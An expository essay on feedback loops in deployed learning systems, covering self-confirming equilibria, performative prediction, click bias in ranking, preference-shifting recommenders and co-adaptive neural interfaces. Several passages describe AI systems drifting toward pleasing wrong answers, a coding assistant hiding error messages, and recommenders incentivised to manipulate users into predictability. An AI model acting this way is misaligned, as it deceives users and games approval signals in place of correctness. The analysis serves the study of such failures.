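Their example is a gambler who repeatedly bets on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. The urn holds 45 black, 35 green and 10 yellow balls, but the gambler knows only that there are 90 in total. After each draw, the gambler learns only whether the bet won. Someone who keeps betting on green wins 39% of the time and correctly concludes that 35 balls are green, but may suppose that the other 55 are split about evenly between black and yellow. Green then looks like the best bet, so the gambler keeps choosing it, although black would win half the time. Further bets on green make the estimate for green more precise but don't reveal how many of the other balls are black.

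Some false beliefs are not stable in this way, because acting on them produces evidence against them. In *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) imagine a ruler who taxes a peasant's corn lightly in peacetime and heavily in war. An adviser sees that revenue is higher in the heavy-tax years and recommends heavy taxes all the time. If the ruler agrees, the peasant eats the seed corn instead of planting it, and revenue falls to zero, which shows that the adviser was wrong.

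In their contrasting example, two countries attract a foreign investor by granting it monopolies. Now and then one country refuses, and the investor moves everything to the other. Economists who study the record conclude that a country that refuses loses all its investment. But the two countries have never refused at the same time. If they did, the investor would stay in both, and each country's total welfare would be 4 instead of the 3.3 that the economists estimate under monopoly. The mistaken belief keeps the countries from refusing together, so they never see the result that would disprove it.

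People can escape such a trap by experimenting more or by reasoning from what they know about the other players' interests. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) builds that kind of reasoning into a stricter version of the concept. Economists who knew the investor's profits, for example, could work out that it would stay. Caution can make the trap harder to leave. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2015) shows that the more people dislike unknown odds, the more self-confirming equilibria there are, because experience removes the uncertainty about the familiar option but not about the alternatives.

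Self-confirming drift has the same structure, except that the gambler always finds out whether a bet won, while the travel assistant doesn't find out whether an answer was right. Battigalli (2026), in *Non-Nash Probabilistic Equilibria*, calls the gambler's situation "observed payoffs", meaning that the feedback reveals the payoff whatever action the player takes. When this holds, and when what players can learn about the others doesn't depend on their own actions, self-confirming and Nash equilibria lead to the same behaviour. If the payoff is correctness, the travel assistant lacks observed payoffs. Users thank it for both right and wrong answers, so it can't tell how often the answers it gives every day are correct, let alone the ones it has stopped giving.

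This is why experimenting would correct the gambler's mistake but not the assistant's. A gambler who bet on black for long enough would discover that it wins half the time. If the system in the 70/80 model tried more correct outputs, it would find that users react favourably to 70% of them, compared with 80% of the wrong ones. Both figures are accurate, and they support the drift. The system needs a different kind of observation to correct it.

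### Performative prediction

A second theory deals with models that change the data they learn from. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. Because the bank charges high interest to those it considers risky, its prediction makes them more likely to default.

Let θ stand for the model's settings, D(θ) for the data that arise when people use the model with those settings, and ℓ for the loss, a measure of error. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a model can be the best:

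- A *performatively stable* model has the lowest loss on the data that it produces itself: θ_S minimises the average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over data *z* from D(θ_S).
- A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest loss when each model is tested on its own data: θ_O minimises the average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over data *z* from D(θ).

The first definition compares models on the same fixed data, while the second evaluates each model on the data that result from deploying it. Retraining searches only for stable models, because it always fits the next model to data from the current one.

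Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each coin carries a mark *x*, which is +1 or −1. The forecast for heads is ½ + θ*x*, and the true probability is ½ + μ*x* + εθ*x*, where μ is the coin's natural bias and ε is how strongly the forecast influences the coin. If μ and ε are both 0.2, a forecaster who ignores the influence chooses θ = 0.2, but using that forecast raises the true bias to 0.24. Retraining gives θ = 0.24, which raises the bias to 0.248, and the process settles at μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The forecaster now gives coins marked +1 a 75% chance of heads, and they land heads 75% of the time. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and further retraining changes nothing.

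However, the optimal θ is μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33. This exaggerates the bias but also makes the coins more predictable, which lowers the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183. So the optimal model is not necessarily better for the people it affects. A bank could also reduce its errors by making its customers easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that, for suitably smooth and curved loss functions, retraining converges to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. If the response is too strong, retraining can swing back and forth forever. Under similar assumptions about the loss, a weak response also keeps the stable model close to the optimal one. Without such limits, the stable model can be arbitrarily worse than the optimal one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples of this, and others in which methods that look for a stable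 model end at the worst possible model.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a predictor as stable when the data it induces cannot refute its optimality, which is very close to a self-confirming belief. In the 70/80 model, retraining leaves the system unchanged only when every output is correct or every output is wrong. The all-wrong state is robust because any few correct outputs that appear soon vanish with retraining. The all-correct state is not, since a few pleasing mistakes are enough to move the system away from it.

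The bank eventually sees who defaults, though, so its model is fitted to real outcomes, even if the bank helped cause them, while the travel assistant's model is fitted only to users' thanks. Performative stability explains why retraining stops correcting such a system, but the damage also requires a feedback signal that doesn't reliably match whether the answers are correct.

### What the drift is not

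*Proxy failure* is a much broader term than self-confirming drift. It covers any case where pursuing a proxy harms the real goal, even without a closed loop or hidden evidence. If a call centre rewards staff for short calls, some will hang up early. Callers then ring back and complain, so the centre's own records show the problem. Self-confirming drift is a proxy failure in which the system's later data lack such evidence of harm.

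*Sycophancy* can exist without drift, as in a model that has flattered people since its release and has not changed. Drift can also happen without flattery. For example, a coding assistant might learn to hide error messages because users keep code that appears to run. By keeping the code, users reward the fault just as they would by thanking the assistant.

*Outside change* makes a model less accurate because the world has changed. A tax assistant that was right in March can be wrong in April because the law changed. Machine-learning researchers call this concept drift, and Perdomo and colleagues treat performative effects as one of its possible causes. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) is about detecting when a model's own predictions cause the change. A developer who has kept an old version of the system can run it on today's requests and score both versions by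 true outcomes. If the old version has become less accurate too, the world has probably changed. If it is as accurate as before and the new version is worse, the updates caused the decline. Comparing the versions by users' reactions would not work, because in the 70/80 model the old version would lose.

*A real change in what users want* can look in the logs the same as drift. Students may want full explanations during the term and short reminders the night before an exam. An assistant that starts giving shorter answers then, and gets more thanks for them, is following a change in what its users need, and so in which answers are right. One clue that the change is real is that people who have never used the assistant have changed in the same way.

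### When users come to prefer the drifted output

That clue points to a harder case, in which the users' wants have changed because of the system. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, extend the model of Ferbach and colleagues to cover it. They describe each output by a list of features, such as tone or topic, and users' preferences by a list of weights *w* on those features. Users tend to choose outputs that match their weights, and the system retrains on their choices. Then the users change as well:

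new *w* = (1 − β) · old *w* + β · (average features of the system's new outputs)

where β is the speed at which people get used to what they see.

If the system trains only on users' choices, it can end up producing only one output, with users' preferences matching it perfectly. Any possible output can become that one, depending on the starting position. The proof of this lock-in covers only cases in which one output already makes up more than three-quarters of the total and users' preferences are already close to it, so it shows that a large lead reinforces itself, but not whether a small one does. If enough outside data is mixed in at every round, the system and its users always settle at the same point, regardless of where they start.

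The shift in preferences is an assumption of this model, not a finding. Wei and colleagues support it with earlier studies in which biased AI writing assistants changed people's opinions on their topic, and in which people who created things with AI produced less varied work.

For questions with a true outcome, the system has still drifted even if users sincerely prefer what it now produces. A traveller who has grown to like reassuring answers still misses the plane when those answers are wrong. The traveller's taste in answers has changed, but correctness depends on the need to catch the flight, which is the same as before. Similarly, some people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments called flattering replies objective, but their sincerity doesn't show that the replies were right.

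Drift is harder to judge in matters of taste, because no external outcome, such as a missed flight, can show whether the change was a mistake. Suppose a writing assistant gradually moves toward short, punchy sentences, and its user comes to like them. There is a good case for accepting the new preference. People acquire most of their tastes through exposure, and someone who learns to love jazz by hearing a lot of it has not made an error. The user's earlier taste was also shaped by outside influences, and a developer who restored it would be claiming to know better than the user what the user likes.

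The case against is that the developer can't count the user's growing satisfaction as proof that the updates were improvements. In the model of Wei and colleagues, users could have ended up equally content with any of the possible outputs, given a different start. If the same process would have produced approval for long, ornate sentences, then approval of short ones is no evidence that short ones were the better choice. The new taste is still genuine, though, and this argument is no reason to take the short sentences away.

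How much this matters depends on how much of the users' taste the assistant created. A developer could estimate that by keeping the assistant's style fixed for a randomly chosen group of users, then later asking all users to choose between unlabelled samples of the old and new styles. If only the users with the changing assistant had come to prefer punchy sentences, the assistant probably caused the preference, though this wouldn't show which group was better off.

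## How a system selects its own evidence

In the 70/80 model, drift starts because users prefer some wrong outputs to right ones. A system can also go wrong without this preference, because it selects the outputs that users can react to. Users can't click on a link they were never shown, and they don't complain about answers to questions they have stopped asking.

### Two equally good items

Suppose a help site has two articles, A and B, on the same problem, and readers are equally likely to click either one when they see it. The site shows one article at a time, and the chance that it shows each article is proportional to that article's past clicks, starting from one click each. If A gets the next click, the count becomes 2 to 1, and the site shows A two-thirds of the time.

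After two new clicks, the chance that both went to A is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both went to B is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for an even split. The pattern continues. After *n* new clicks, any particular sequence in which A got *k* of them has probability

*k*! (*n* − *k*)! / (*n* + 1)!

There are *n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!) such sequences, so the total probability that A got *k* clicks is 1/(*n* + 1) for every *k* from 0 to *n*.

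Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a coloured ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. A's share of the clicks eventually settles, and it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. The more popular article ends up with at least 75% of the clicks in half of all cases, and at least 90% in a fifth of them. Its lead is not evidence of quality, because an article with a mistake that readers can't spot is as likely to end up ahead as the correct one.

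Nothing in the process corrects an early accident, because A's expected share after the next click always equals its current share. Click counts alone are misleading because they ignore how often the site showed each article. If the site's staff divided each article's clicks by the number of times the site showed it, they would find that the two rates were about equal.

If readers do click on one article more readily, it eventually gets nearly all the clicks. *Asymptotics in response-adaptive designs generated by a two-color, randomly reinforced urn* (May and Flournoy, 2009) studies clinical trials that assign more patients to whichever treatment has done better so far. In these trials, the better treatment's share of patients converges to 1. But this can take a very long time. If readers click on A 11% of the time and on B 10%, A's clicks grow roughly as B's clicks to the power of 1.1. For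 the ratio between them to rise tenfold, B's clicks would have to grow ten-billion-fold. The article that readers click on more readily also need not be the correct one.

Many systems favour the leader more strongly than this because they show only their top few items. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* describes an urn in which each added ball matches the majority colour among three draws. On the help site, an article with 60% of the clicks would get 65% of the showings. Under this rule, each article's share always goes to 0 or 1, so chance determines which of two equally good articles effectively disappears.

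The site could instead choose the article at random some of the time. This pulls the shares back toward one half, but slowly. If one showing in ten is random, the expected distance from one half shrinks by half only when the total number of clicks grows about a thousandfold. Analysing the random showings separately works much better. A few thousand would be enough to establish that readers like the two articles about equally.

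### Clicks in ranked lists

People mostly read search results from the top and often stop early. Joachims and colleagues tracked students' eyes as they used Google to answer ten questions. The students looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked the first far more often.

Students might have favored the first result because Google had put the better one there, so for some students the researchers secretly swapped the top two results or reversed the whole list. In the normal and swapped lists combined, when independent judges thought the first result more relevant, students who clicked only one of the top two chose the first 34 times and the second 2 times. When the judges preferred the second result, students still chose the first 15 times and the second 9 times. Relevance clearly affected clicks, but so did position. With reversed lists, students also settled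 for results that the judges had ranked lower. A click meant only that a result was the most promising one a student had noticed.

This is why Joachims and colleagues treat a click only as a sign that the user preferred that result to the skipped ones above it. These inferred preferences matched the judges' preferences 81% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 90% of the time. Swapping or reversing the list made no significant difference.

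The researchers also tested the rule that a clicked result is better than the unclicked one just below it. This matched the judges 84% of the time on normal lists, but only about 70% on reversed ones. The rule always favours the higher-ranked result, so on normal lists it would have matched the judges 62% of the time even if everyone had clicked the first link blindly. In that case, a developer using the rule would have found steady support for the existing ranking in clicks that reflected no judgement.

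Comparisons with skipped results have the opposite fault, because they can only contradict the order on the screen. A click on the top result produces none. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, note that systems trained on such comparisons tend to turn the list upside down. They proposed correcting for position directly. In their simplest model, a user clicks on a result if they see it and find it relevant:

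P(click at rank *r*) = *p*ᵣ × P(relevant)

where *p*ᵣ, the propensity, is the chance that a user looks at rank *r*. If each click counts as 1/*p*ᵣ clicks, the propensity cancels out, leaving an estimate of relevance.

Suppose 1,000 people search for the same thing. Everyone sees the first result, and 30% find it relevant, so it gets 300 clicks. Only one in ten looks as far down as the tenth result, but 60% of that group find it relevant, so it gets 60 clicks. The first result gets five times as many clicks, even though the tenth is relevant to twice as many people. Weighting each click on the tenth result by 10, because only one in ten people saw it, raises its total to 600, while the first result stays at 300.

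To estimate the propensities, the search engine can move its top result to a random lower rank in a small share of searches. The result is the same, so any drop in its click rate must come from its position. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel did this for a week on a search engine for scientific articles, then trained two rankers on three weeks of clicks, one with weights and one without. When they mixed results from both rankers into single lists, users clicked more on the weighted ranker's results in 95 searches, more on the unweighted ranker's in 60, and equally on both in 102. In simulations, more data barely helped the unweighted ranker, while the weighted one came close to a ranker trained on complete human judgements.

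The correction cannot recover what people would have thought of a result that nobody ever sees, because its propensity is zero. Large weights also magnify accidents, since an accidental click at rank 10 counts ten times, just as a deliberate one does. This is why the unweighted ranker did better in the simulations when there was little data. Capping the weights helps but leaves some bias.

The propensities can be wrong as well. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) reports that how results look on the page, invalid clicks and deliberate attacks also affect click data from real search engines, which may make the estimates less accurate. The method uses fixed weights that rise from 1 at the first rank to only 2.51 at the tenth. These weights came from click ratios and an adjustable setting, so they partly depend on judgement.

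A chat assistant that samples its replies from a probability distribution has one advantage here, because the software can calculate the exact chance of each reply. But most possible replies are so unlikely that their weights would be enormous, and the software doesn't know the chance that a given user will react at all.

More fundamentally, weighting corrects for who saw a result but not for how well they judged it. The method tolerates mistaken clicks if users are more likely to click on a relevant result they have seen than on an irrelevant one, and if that difference is the same for all results. A misleading headline that attracts more clicks than an honest one violates this assumption. Even with perfect propensities, the system would still learn to treat the misleading headline as the one people prefer.

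### Recommenders that change their users

Search engines mostly respond to a need the user already has. Recommender systems, which choose videos, news or products for people who haven't asked for anything specific, may also affect what people want later. By the late 2010s many people worried that such systems trapped users in "filter bubbles", but the evidence from real platforms was mixed. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) cites a study of the film site MovieLens in which both the recommendations and the films people engaged with became less varied over time. It also cites a Facebook study in which users' own choices limited what they saw more than the algorithm did, and several studies of online news that found no bubble.

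Jiang and colleagues distinguished the system's narrow selection of items from the way repeated exposure changes a person's interest in an item, two effects that the debate had conflated. They call a user's interests degenerate if those interests move without limit away from where they started. They proved that this happens under surprisingly weak conditions if the system keeps showing the same item. Roughly, it is enough that interest above some level always has a chance of rising further, and interest below that level always has a chance of falling.

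They then simulated a user who sees five items at a time, with each click or non-click slightly changing the user's interest in that item. The recommenders ranged from one that chose at random to one that knew the user's interests perfectly and always showed the favourites. More accurate recommenders drove interests to extremes faster. The one with perfect knowledge was the fastest, and those that had to learn from clicks, and so tried out more items, were slower. Random choice was the slowest, but even it didn't prevent degeneration.

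Adding random exploration usually slows the process, but it can speed it up by helping the system find the most habit-forming items. Continually adding new items was a more dependable remedy, since the system then need not show any of them indefinitely. These results depend on the assumption that exposure reinforces interest, and people who get bored of seeing the same thing would behave differently.

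In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ask whether a system could learn to change its users because doing so improves its score. They consider a news recommender that developers judge by how well it predicts clicks. It can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its audience easier to predict. For example, inflammatory articles might drive moderate readers away and leave readers with extreme but consistent tastes.

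A system trained only on immediate results may still learn the second method, although developers often assume it can't because the benefits come later. Krueger and colleagues tested this assumption with a simple game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but loses a full point in the next. A program that maximizes only its current reward should defect, and ordinary training mostly produced that result. The researchers then added an outer layer of training, which ran many copies of the program and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. With this layer, many programs learned to cooperate, sacrificing immediate reward for a better future position. The equivalent in a recommender would be showing someone a worse article today because it makes that person more predictable tomorrow.

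In a simulated news service, recommenders trained with the outer layer were more accurate, but they also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. The audience typically collapsed to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. Krueger and colleagues built the possibility of such changes into the simulation, so it can't show how common they are. It does show that a change in the training method can make recommenders change their audience faster, even when the official goal stays the same. A company that runs several versions of a product and keeps the one with the best monthly figures is applying a similar outer layer by hand.

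They also tried a remedy, rotating the programs among separate copies of the environment so that no program benefited from the changes it had caused. This worked in the simple game but not in the news service.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, made harm measurable by scoring the same recommendations against different versions of a user's preferences. Their simulated users gradually adopted preferences that were easier to satisfy. Some preferences also made users' choices more predictable, which created an incentive for a recommender to push users toward them. One recommender maximised immediate engagement, another maximised long-term engagement, and a third maximised long-term engagement with a penalty for shifting preferences.

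| Recommender | Engagement at the time | Value by users' initial preferences | Value by "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

"Natural" preferences are those users would have developed with random recommendations. The long-run recommender scores best on engagement, the only one of these measures that companies normally see, and worst on the other two. The penalty reverses this but reduces engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that neither of the other two measures is a clear standard of what is good for people. People have good reasons to change their minds, and a random feed is an odd model of life without a recommender.

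A real company can't observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from simulated users' choices. The model correctly ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but it overestimated how well the unpenalised one served users. Judged by users' initial preferences, the unpenalised long-run recommender scored −0.08, but the model estimated 1.28. So a developer could use such a model to compare designs before launch, but should not rely on its estimate of how much harm a design does.

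Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no one had yet measured how much manipulation of preferences occurs in practice. Their simulation, like the earlier ones, shows that an incentive to manipulate preferences can exist and that its effects would not be visible in ordinary engagement figures.

### When dissatisfied users leave

Xiu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*, provide direct evidence from a real product that failures change which requests a system receives. From the logs of a voice assistant at Apple, they took one request from each of about 14,000 users, had people judge whether the response was helpful, and looked at when each user next spoke to the assistant. They adjusted for the device, the type of request, the time of day and how active the user had been before.

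Users were less likely to return after an unhelpful response. The gap was largest after about 24 hours, at 3.2 percentage points, and faded within about a week. This was not an experiment, so some unrecorded difference between the users could explain part of the gap.

The longer-term changes may matter more. Xiu and colleagues followed 5,000 users for six months and measured how unusual their requests were with a perplexity score, which is higher when the wording is harder for a language model to predict. "What is the weather" scores 3.3, while "How many inches of snow are we supposed to get" scores 20.4. New users' scores were 30% higher than existing users' in the first month, but gradually fell to the same level. Some new users had learned to ask simpler things, and others had left. Those who left had made more unusual requests, averaging 10.6 compared with 7.5 for those who stayed.

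The assistant failed on about 20% of unusual requests and 7% of ordinary ones. Suppose that unusual requests fall from 30% of the total to 10% as people give up on them. The share of helpful responses then rises from 89% to 92%, although the assistant hasn't improved. If it also learned from these logs, it would have fewer examples of the requests it handles badly. Failures can also disappear from training data because of how software processes it, even if users don't change their behavior. For example, the developers of a coding assistant dropped its failed tool calls from training.

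Surveys have a related problem, because dissatisfied users are less likely to be around to answer them. Xiu and colleagues calculate that a survey of active users could show 68% satisfaction when the true figure is 60%, but they assume that dissatisfied users are 30 percentage points less likely to return, almost ten times the largest gap they measured. With a gap of 3.2 points, the same formula gives less than 61%. Temporary absences therefore distort surveys only slightly, and the larger danger comes from people who leave for good or stop making certain requests.

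When users leave, the same training that improved a system can start to make it worse. For example, a travel assistant might have 100 equally active users, who all thank it for 70% of its correct answers. Fifty of them dislike false reassurance and thank it for only 20% of its wrong answers, while the other fifty thank it for 80%. Wrong answers get thanks 50% of the time on average, so training on thanks makes the assistant more accurate. But the first group is also more likely to leave after a bad answer. Once fewer than ten of them remain, wrong answers get thanks more than 70% of the time, and training on thanks makes the assistant less accurate. This happens without any user changing their mind, and the assistant's approval rating goes up in the process.

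To limit these distortions, Xiu and colleagues recommend surveying a sample of all users, including inactive ones, and making sure test sets include enough unusual requests from newcomers. Newcomers are particularly informative because they haven't yet learned what the assistant can't do. Someone who stopped asking about snowfall months ago leaves no failed request in this month's logs, so the developer would have to ask that person directly or look at their earliest requests.

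## Two learners: the user and the brain-computer interface

Users who stay with a system often learn to work around it, for example by rephrasing a question until a voice assistant understands it. If the assistant also trains on the new phrasing, the user and the assistant are co-adapting. Researchers have studied this process most precisely in brain-computer interfaces and similar devices, because they can record both the user's activity and the movement the software turns it into.

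### One error measure for both learners

Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015), in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, treat the user and the software as two halves of a communication line. The user's half, the encoder, turns an intention into neural activity, and the software's half is the decoder. If *x* is the cursor position that the user wants, *y* the recorded activity and *x̂* the position that the cursor actually takes, then at each moment *t*

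*y*ₜ = *Ax*ₜ + noise

*x̂*ₜ = *Fy*ₜ + *Gx̂*ₜ₋₁

*A* describes the encoder, that is, how strongly each recorded signal responds to the intention. *F* determines how much the decoder relies on each signal, and *G* carries over part of the previous position, which smooths the cursor's path. Engineers can set *F* and *G* directly, but *A* changes only if the user learns.

Both learners aim to minimise the average squared distance between *x̂* and *x*, and they co-adapt by taking turns at lowering it. The user finds a better *A* for the current decoder, the software computes the best *F* and *G* for the new *A*, and so on.

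But if only the final error matters, the user and the decoder don't need to take turns adapting. A computer can search pairs of encoders and decoders in advance for the best one. Engineers can then give the user that pair's decoder, keep it fixed, and let the user learn the matching encoder. The search covers every pair that co-adaptation could reach, so co-adaptation can't end with a lower error than the best fixed decoder gives once the user has fully learned it.

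This argument assumes that the search succeeds, that the user is trying to minimise squared error, and that the engineers know which encoders a person can learn. Without a limit on the encoder, the best solution would be for neurons to fire infinitely strongly and drown out the noise. Merel and colleagues therefore penalise strong signals and patterns of activity far from the user's natural ones. They also assume that the statistics of the noise stay the same, but in practice these change, so even a perfectly chosen decoder may need refitting.

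The researchers tested the idea on people without implants. A sensor tracked their body movements, and software converted these into artificial neural signals, which a decoder used to move a cursor along a line. The researchers made the obvious strategy, moving both hands left or right, noisier than some less obvious ones. In nearly all cases, participants reached targets faster with the precomputed decoder than with one fitted to the obvious strategy. The main exception was a condition in which two participants happened to move mostly one hand. This changed the distance between their hands, which was a clean signal, so their "obvious" decoder was already good. The results show that people can learn a well-chosen fixed decoder, but the comparison didn't include one that kept adapting.

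In *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space*, Rabadi (2016) objects that software usually has no access to the user's intention, or to what the user counts as an error. Engineers therefore can't compute the best decoder in advance, so they need to know whether co-adaptation beats the fixed decoder they have. Rabadi proves that it does, with high probability, if its total loss plus a safety margin is below the lowest loss that the user could expect with the fixed decoder. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, which concerns only the best possible decoder. But engineers can check the condition only if they know that lowest expected loss, and Rabadi acknowledges that they often don't.

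### Mirror-image solutions

Merel and colleagues started their search from different random points and repeatedly reached the same error with different encoders and decoders. *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, 2024) shows how this can happen, using a model with one signal and one dimension.

Suppose the target is at 1. The user produces activity *E*, and the decoder multiplies it by *D*, so the cursor goes to *DE* and the squared error is (1 − *DE*)². If *E* and *D* are both 0.9, the cursor reaches 0.81 and the error is 0.04. If both are −0.9, the user's activity and the decoder's mapping are both reversed, so the cursor still reaches 0.81 and the error is the same. But if only one changes sign, the cursor goes to −0.81 and the error is 3.28.

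The error therefore depends only on how well the two match. Infinitely many pairs have no error at all, such as 2 and 0.5, or −4 and −0.25. Madduri narrows these down by adding a cost for effort:

user's cost = (1 − *DE*)² + λ*E*²

decoder's cost = (1 − *DE*)² + λ*D*²

If λ is between 0 and 1, this leaves two stable solutions, *E* = *D* = √(1 − λ) and *E* = *D* = −√(1 − λ). With λ = 0.19, these are the 0.9 and −0.9 above. Both are Nash equilibria, since neither learner can lower its own cost by changing alone. Which one they reach depends on where they start. If both adjust gradually and at the same speed, they reach the positive solution if *E* + *D* starts positive and the negative one if it starts negative. So a user who starts at −0.2 with a decoder at 0.5 ends up reversing their habit.

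Both solutions work equally well for the user. Someone new to the device might find the negative decoder backwards, but a user who has learned it can move the cursor just as accurately. The error in both cost functions measures the distance to the user's actual target, so the user also benefits when the decoder lowers it.

### When the score is a reaction

Outside the laboratory there is usually no marked target, so the software can't compute this error. It could use brain responses to mistakes instead, but suppose it scores itself by how rarely the user corrects the cursor. If the user's activity *E* is 1 and the user doesn't correct misses smaller than 0.3, *D* = 1 and *D* = 0.75 both get a perfect score, although the second leaves the cursor a quarter of the way short.

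If the software also has a small penalty on *D*, it will reduce *D* to just above 0.7, the lowest value that avoids corrections. The user may get used to this and start to tolerate misses of up to 0.5, and the next updates will lower *D* to just above 0.5. The log still contains no corrections, although the squared error has risen from 0 to almost 0.25. The user and the decoder are again in stable agreement, but this now indicates only that the user has stopped objecting.

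A user who cares about accuracy could compensate by producing almost twice as much activity. The cursor would then reach the target again, but the user would be doing work that the decoder used to do, and there would still be no corrections.

The same thing could happen with speech interfaces, which turn the neural activity of attempted speech into text or a synthetic voice. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Neurons to Conversation* that when such a device decodes words or meanings instead of basic speech sounds, its expectations about language can dominate the neural evidence. The device may then produce a fluent sentence that the user didn't intend. If correcting it takes a minute of tiring effort, some users will leave it as it is, and a system that learns from uncorrected sentences would treat it as a success.

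### Controlling a cursor with forearm muscles

*Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) tested the two-learner model on people. The study used muscle signals, which pose a similar decoding problem to brain signals but don't require surgery.

Fourteen people wore 64 electrodes on one forearm and tried to keep a blue cursor on a red target that moved unpredictably around a screen. Their muscle activity set the cursor's velocity. Each person completed sixteen five-minute trials, and in every trial the decoder began with random weights, so at first the cursor barely obeyed. About every 20 seconds, the software computed the decoder that would have worked best on the latest 20 seconds of data and blended it with the old one:

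new decoder = α · old decoder + (1 − α) · best recent decoder

The slow version used α = 0.75 and the fast one α = 0.25. After three updates, or about a minute, 42% of the original decoder remains in the slow version and less than 2% in the fast one.

The "best" decoder minimised tracking error plus a penalty on the size of its weights. The strength of the penalty, λ, was either 100 or 1,000, and the starting weights were either all positive or all negative. Each participant tried all eight combinations of settings twice.

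Tracking improved during the trials, and significantly more with the slow decoder (*p* = 0.0001). Neither the penalty (*p* = 0.33) nor the starting weights (*p* = 0.67) significantly affected the improvement. The researchers also estimated each user's encoder from the relation between muscle activity and what was on the screen. These estimates changed less during trials with the fast decoder, which suggests that the decoder was changing too quickly for people to learn.

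Madduri suggests that the slow decoder may also have done better because random fluctuations in muscle activity affected it less. When three-quarters of a decoder is replaced every 20 seconds, it depends heavily on what the user did in the last 20 seconds. But many of the best adaptive decoders for implanted devices update quickly, possibly because their users have more experience. In pilot tests with muscle signals, a middle setting of α = 0.5 worked about as well as the slow one. *Feature Selection and Decoder Design for Closed-loop Neural Interface Learning* (2026), a later thesis from the same university, reports that the decoder's adaptation settings also determined how quickly users learned in a task that combined tracking with making selections.

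The effort penalty had a less visible effect because users made up for a weaker decoder by working harder. With the higher penalty, the decoder's weights were smaller (*p* < 0.001) and the users' estimated encoders were larger (*p* < 0.05), but tracking was about equally good.

The one-dimensional model predicts this. If the user's penalty is λ_E and the decoder's is λ_D, the two learners settle where

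*DE* = 1 − √(λ_E · λ_D) and *E*/*D* = √(λ_D/λ_E)

When both penalties are 0.01, the cursor goes 99% of the way to the target, and *E* and *D* are both about 1. If the decoder's penalty rises to 0.09, the cursor still goes 97% of the way, but *E* rises to 1.71 and *D* falls to 0.57. Accuracy hardly changes, but the user's activity increases by about 70%. Each solution also has a mirror image, in which the signs of *E* and *D* are both reversed.

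The actual trade-off was less exact than this. Cursors moved faster with the low penalty. With the stronger decoder, some people kept the same speed and reduced their effort, some kept up their effort and went faster, and others did some of both.

Shifting effort to the user isn't always bad. *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026) quotes Sam Burden, one of the study's senior authors, on using an interface in rehabilitation to produce muscle activity that would otherwise be hard to elicit through instructions. But a company that measured only tracking accuracy could shift effort to its customers by accident, and it would have to measure that effort too in order to notice.

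### Which learner changed?

In the muscle experiment, the researchers know exactly how the decoder changed because they have its weights, but they have to infer how the user changed. Waggoner (2026) argues in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* that their method can't infer the user's changes reliably, because its estimates describe the user and the decoder together.

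The method takes a stretch of time during which the decoder is fixed, and finds the encoder that best predicts the user's activity *u* from the situation on the screen *x*. With one signal, this is simple regression:

estimated encoder = Σ*ux* / Σ*x*²

Waggoner's proof constructs two users who behave differently but produce the same estimate. Suppose the situation is *x* = 1 twice in a row. The first user always responds with twice *x*, so *u* is 2 both times and the estimate is (2 + 2)/2 = 2. The second user responds with 3 and then with 1, and the estimate is (3 + 1)/2 = 2 again. The second user's behaviour changed a great deal within the stretch, but the estimate depends only on the average. Waggoner shows that a user could vary their behaviour like this in every stretch without changing any of the estimates.

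The method can miss changes in the user, but it would be worse for the conclusions of Madduri and colleagues if the estimate changed when the user hadn't. Waggoner explains informally how this can happen. The decoder affects where the cursor goes, and so which situations the user has to respond to. For example, a user might respond in proportion to the distance from the target, up to a maximum of 2. If a good decoder keeps the distances at 1 and 2, the user responds with 1 and 2, and the estimate is (1 + 4)/5 = 1. If a worse decoder lets the distances grow to 2 and 4, the same user responds with 2 both times, and the estimate drops to (4 + 8)/20 = 0.6.

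How much this matters depends on how people respond. If a user's responses were exactly proportional to the situation, the estimate would be the same wherever the cursor went, apart from noise. But muscles have limits, so some error of this kind is likely. This error could account for part of the difference between the fast and slow decoders, but neither the theorem nor the original data show how large that part is.

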